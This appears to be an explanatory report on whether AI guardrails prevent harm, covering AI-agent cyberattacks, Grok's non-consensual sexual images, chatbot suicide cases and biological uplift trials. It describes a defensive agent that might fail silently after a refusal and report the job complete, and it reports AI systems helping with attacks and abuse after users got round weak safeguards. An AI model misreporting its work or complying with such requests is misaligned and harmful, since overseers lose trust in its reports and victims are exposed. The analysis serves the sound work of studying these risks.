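Adiniaev and colleagues also put their 500 consumer health questions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only 25 were both rerouted by Fable 5's safeguards and declined by Gemini, and Opus 4.8 may have answered those. A person using both chatbots would seldom have gone without an answer, although someone who used only one might not have known to try another.

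Guardrails can still often affect people who work in a restricted field, even when most requests pass. Fallbacks affected few Fable 5 sessions overall at launch, but they affected nearly half of these health questions.

The harm from having to switch models also varies. Spending twenty minutes finding another model barely matters to someone preparing a news digest, but during a break-in it gives the intruder twenty more minutes inside the system. An automated agent may not be able to switch at all. Campbell and colleagues warn that a defensive agent could fail silently after a refusal and report the job complete, leaving the system exposed.

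For someone in distress, a later answer may not make up for a refusal. Professionals in Tang and colleagues' study feared that a person who already felt hopeless would take a refusal as proof that even a machine did not want to help. They still generally supported sending people in crisis to human care, but advised that the chatbot acknowledge the person's feelings first. This could reduce the harm without allowing dangerous answers.

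## Harm from misuse that safeguards let through

Attackers have used AI systems to break into computer networks, and other users have made sexual images of women who never agreed to them. Families have sued chatbot companies over teenagers' suicides. In some cases, a guardrail meant to stop the harmful request failed. In others, nobody had built one, or the developer had released the model in a form that let users remove the guardrail. Whether a stricter guardrail would have prevented the harm also depends on what other means the user had.

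### Cyberattacks since September 2026

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the effects on victims ranged from outages to attackers getting into their systems. The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct a language model through an attack with little human help. Developers originally built these frameworks to test defences. The best known, ARTEX, is publicly available.

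The FBI's 5 December warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), describes ARTEX as one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks. It says such campaigns have targeted critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) notes that the FBI named neither the victims nor the attackers.

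One victim, the European Commission, has come forward. Martin (2026) reports in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* that an attack in October disrupted the Commission's personnel systems, including payroll and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. The Commission took several services offline as a precaution, which may have caused some of the disruption. It found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly.

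A much larger campaign, which began on 17 October, targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The security company CrowdStrike attributes it to Vapor Panda, a group backed by the Chinese state. Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, reports that about 140 organisations were compromised in 11 days, including some where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attackers got in. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) gives a narrower count of nine organisations with confirmed activity after the break-in.

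AI mainly made these attacks faster and cheaper. CrowdStrike told Kapko that human attackers typically issued up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses. Martin (2026) quotes its view that the agents' tools "provide no new capability" to a typical attacker in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. Many victims were therefore already vulnerable, and AI made more of them worth attacking.

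### Whether stricter guardrails would have stopped the attacks

The NCSC says attackers combined the frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to models without permission. Stricter guardrails would affect open models and resold access differently.

Vapor Panda used the Chinese model DeepSeek and another commercial model, according to CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). Tighter safeguards on Claude or ChatGPT would not have affected the group's use of DeepSeek. DeepSeek could have screened the group's requests if they went through its own online service, but no outside classifier would have had access to them if the group ran a downloaded copy.

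DeepSeek's models have some trained safeguards. Eric Loui of CrowdStrike said that those on older open models are easy to overcome, and that an attacker who meets a refusal can start a new session. Safeguards this weak do little to prevent misuse. A developer could train stronger ones, but anyone who has the model's weights can retrain it to comply.

Developers have more opportunity to intervene when access is resold. If the reseller passes requests to a closed model, the developer's classifiers still screen each request, so stricter classifiers could stop some attacks. Account reviews are less effective because a reseller's account may mix the traffic of many customers. Closing the account does not stop those customers from buying access elsewhere.

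Developers' reports show that attackers also use closed models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop (2026) reported that these included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits. Anthropic's policy forbids malicious hacking, so any help Claude gave with it before the company intervened was a guardrail failure.

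The misuse involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that no Fable or Mythos-class model was involved, except in one case of distillation. This is only weak evidence that Fable's stricter classifiers worked, because Fable was on general release for about nine weeks of the nine-month period and Anthropic may need months to discover some operations.

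An earlier study by Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, states that 67.3% of the accounts (about 560) had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware. The study shows what detected attackers wanted from the model, but it is a poor measure of damage because a person can write malware with Claude's help and never manage to use it.

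### Sexual images made without consent

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, xAI's Grok, to undress women in photographs. Grok often complied, and its pictures appeared publicly in replies to the women's own posts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days and estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Its count included adults in underwear or swimwear, and the group did not know who had consented, so the number of non-consensual images was probably lower.

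People could already fake such pictures with editing software, but that took skill and time. Here, Grok did nearly all the work from a one-sentence request.

Most of these users did not need a jailbreak. xAI's written policy prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children, but it was barely enforced in Grok. The policy also did not cover degrading pictures that weren't pornographic, such as a stranger's photograph altered to show her in a bikini. The harm therefore came more from a missing guardrail and an overly narrow policy than from attackers bypassing a good filter.

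X first let only paying subscribers request images from Grok's public account. In mid-January it said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. The speed of this change suggests that xAI could have included a similar block from the start. Reporters later found that the new block failed to stop Grok from making some of these images.

A block at launch would probably have prevented much of the harm, even though other "nudification" apps were available. Grok was free, needed no separate app and published its pictures where the victim's friends and colleagues would see them. Many people who joined in because it was easy would not have looked for a specialised tool.

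The European Union has banned AI nudification apps since 2 December 2026, under an amendment to its AI Act that also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The ban makes it unlawful to offer such a product without a guardrail. It should work best against companies that advertise and sell these apps. Regulators will find it much harder to reach someone who runs an open image model at home.

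### Suicide, self-harm and dependence

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on the chatbot service Character.AI. His mother sued the company and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to his death.

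The parents of Adam Raine, who died in April 2025 at age 16, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but that the conversations continued. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its protective measures.

If the complaint is right about the flags, a more sensitive classifier would have made little difference, because the system had already detected the danger. It lacked an effective response, such as ending the discussion of methods or bringing in a person. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and later introduced parental controls that can alert a parent. Character.AI went further and stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters.

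OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. The estimate does not measure how many of them the chatbot harmed or helped.

Deaths among users are also hard to interpret. The world's suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year, so a group of 800 million would have about 72,000 suicides a year even if chatbots had no effect. Some of those people would have used ChatGPT shortly before they died, so the content of a conversation is much stronger evidence that a chatbot contributed to a death than the fact that the conversation took place.

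The data on dependence have a similar weakness. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks as they used ChatGPT. Those who used it more each day reported more loneliness and emotional dependence on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonelier people may have chosen to use it more.

Better training seems to improve the model's replies. OpenAI reported that an update in October 2025 raised the share of acceptable replies in difficult self-harm conversations from 77% to 91%. Nobody knows how many people the update protected. Refusing more often would be a worse remedy, since a refusal can itself hurt someone in distress.

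### Biological weapons

No known biological attack has involved significant help from an AI model. Anthropic's September report includes biological misuse among its seven areas of harm, so the company has found people using Claude for biological work that it forbids. But banning an account for such work doesn't show that the user produced a weapon.

Researchers have instead run controlled studies of uplift. They give one group a model and the internet, give another group only the internet, and compare the results. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes two such trials. The research institute RAND, OpenAI and Active Site, a research organisation, have published others:

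| Study | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2023 | Teams planned a hypothetical attack | No statistically significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students answered questions about the steps involved | Accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, neither statistically significant |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 8 people carried out basic laboratory procedures | No sign of uplift |
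| Anthropic, 2025 | People had up to two days to plan how to acquire a weapon | Average score of 63% with Claude Opus 4 and 25% without it |
| Active Site, 2025 | 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus | 5.2% completed the core tasks with a model and 6.6% without one |

Anthropic's planning trial is the clearest sign of uplift. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and those written with Claude contained substantially fewer critical failures than those written without it. Participants used a version of Claude with its safeguards removed, so the trial measured the help that safeguards would have to block rather than the help ordinary users received. It also tested only written plans, and someone who writes a highly graded plan may still be unable to get the materials or do the laboratory work.

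The two laboratory trials tested that practical work, but neither could detect a modest effect. In Anthropic's pilot, the people without Claude did surprisingly well on the tasks, which left little room for Claude to help. In the Active Site trial, the tasks were so hard that only about four people with a model and five without one completed them, too few to rule out that a model doubles a novice's chances. The group with a model did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

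These trials used models from 2025 or earlier, so they probably understate what current models can do. They also mostly involved people with little training, so they provide little evidence about well-resourced groups, whose staff already have laboratory skills and might need help with a difficult design problem. Anthropic's broad biology safeguards for Fable 5 were partly a response to such groups.

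Since no attack has occurred, nobody can say that a stricter guardrail would have prevented one. The case for strictness rests on the size of the possible harm, which under the cost rule can justify blocking even when misuse is very unlikely.

### What happens when open models catch up

A guardrail on a closed model prevents only the harm that a blocked user would not have done some other way. Suppose a stricter guardrail would stop B attackers. Let c be their chance of success with the closed model, o their chance with the best open model, and s the share who switch to it once blocked. Then:

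attacks prevented = B × (c − s × o)

The next table assumes that the guardrail stops 80 attackers, each of whom would have had a 60% chance of success with the closed model:

| Chance of success with an open model | Attacks prevented if everyone switches | Attacks prevented if half switch |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 44 |
| 40% | 16 | 32 |
| 60% | 0 | 24 |

If everyone the guardrail blocks switches to the open model, the guardrail prevents no attacks once that model is as good as the closed one. If half of them give up instead, it still prevents 24 attacks.

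State-backed hackers belong in the middle column because they have the time and skill to set up another model, and a good framework can partly make up for a weaker model's shortcomings. Many of the people who used Grok to humiliate a stranger belong in the right-hand column. The formula applies even less to someone in distress, who is not looking for a model that will do harm. Better safeguards on a popular chatbot can therefore protect such users even when open models are just as capable.

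A guardrail on a closed model mostly delays determined attackers, perhaps by four to seven months, which is how far UK AISI found leading open models trailed closed ones in cyber ability. Even if they never catch up, each particular attack eventually becomes possible with an open model.

The value of the delay depends on how defenders use it. Software companies have been using it to fix flaws. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes the NCSC's chief executive as saying that major providers now fix hundreds in a single update. But the attacks since September mostly exploited weaknesses that organisations could already have fixed, so more time would not have helped victims who were not using the time they had.

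Such fixes are rarely available in biology, but a delay would still help if governments used it to strengthen barriers that do not depend on the model. Anthropic supports one of these, screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would work just as well against someone using an open model.

A developer can repair a weak classifier on its own service in days. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, however, the developer cannot withdraw them, even if tests later show that the model gives serious help with weapons.

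### Why incident counts mislead

Records of harm contain almost no evidence of a guardrail's successes. If a classifier stops someone from learning how to carry out an attack, no database records the attack that was prevented. The number of blocks is not a reliable measure of prevented harm either, because most blocks are errors and some of the attackers who are blocked will succeed with another tool.

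The amount of recorded misuse also depends on who investigates it. Anthropic can review traffic on its own service and publish what it finds, but nobody can do this for an open model running on an attacker's computer. A list compiled from developers' reports would therefore miss most local misuse of open models and make companies that investigate misuse look worse than those that do not.

Developers could estimate some of what they miss by comparing two ways of detecting misuse. Suppose automated checks find 500 malicious accounts, investigators separately find 400, and 200 are on both lists. If the two methods work independently, then:

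estimated total = 500 × 400 / 200 = 1,000

The two lists contain 700 different accounts, so about 300 would remain undetected. The true number would probably be higher, because attackers who are good at avoiding automated checks may also be good at avoiding investigators.

Trends in detected attacks can also mislead, because the share of attacks detected may change. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October, before the month had ended. The count nearly tripled, but if CrowdStrike had detected 20% of attacks in September and 40% in October, the true totals would have been 225 and 315, an increase of only 40%. The ARTEX framework can leave its own name in the network traffic it generates, which makes its attacks unusually easy to recognise. A stealthier framework could cause more harm while adding fewer attacks to the count.

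Official statements about the trend changed quickly that autumn. On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the rise in software fixes. On 3 November, experts still saw no corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated its "marked rise" to September. Victims may take weeks to discover a break-in, and investigators may take longer to work out how it happened, so data for the most recent months are always the least complete.

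It is also often unclear whether AI caused the harm. US agencies and Microsoft's customers suffered widespread outages in November, most of which officials attributed to technical problems rather than attacks. Johnson reports that the outages appear to have been partly caused by organisations rushing to install fixes for flaws that AI had found, which would mean that this harm came from defensive use. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) describes firms overwhelmed by a rise in attacks that some attribute to AI, though not everyone in the industry agrees.

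Incident counts are least useful for catastrophes. If the chance of an AI-assisted biological attack were 1% a year, there would be a 98% chance of seeing none in two years, compared with 99.98% if the annual chance were 0.01%. Two years without an attack would therefore be weak evidence for the lower risk over the higher one, although the expected harm is a hundred times greater at the higher risk.
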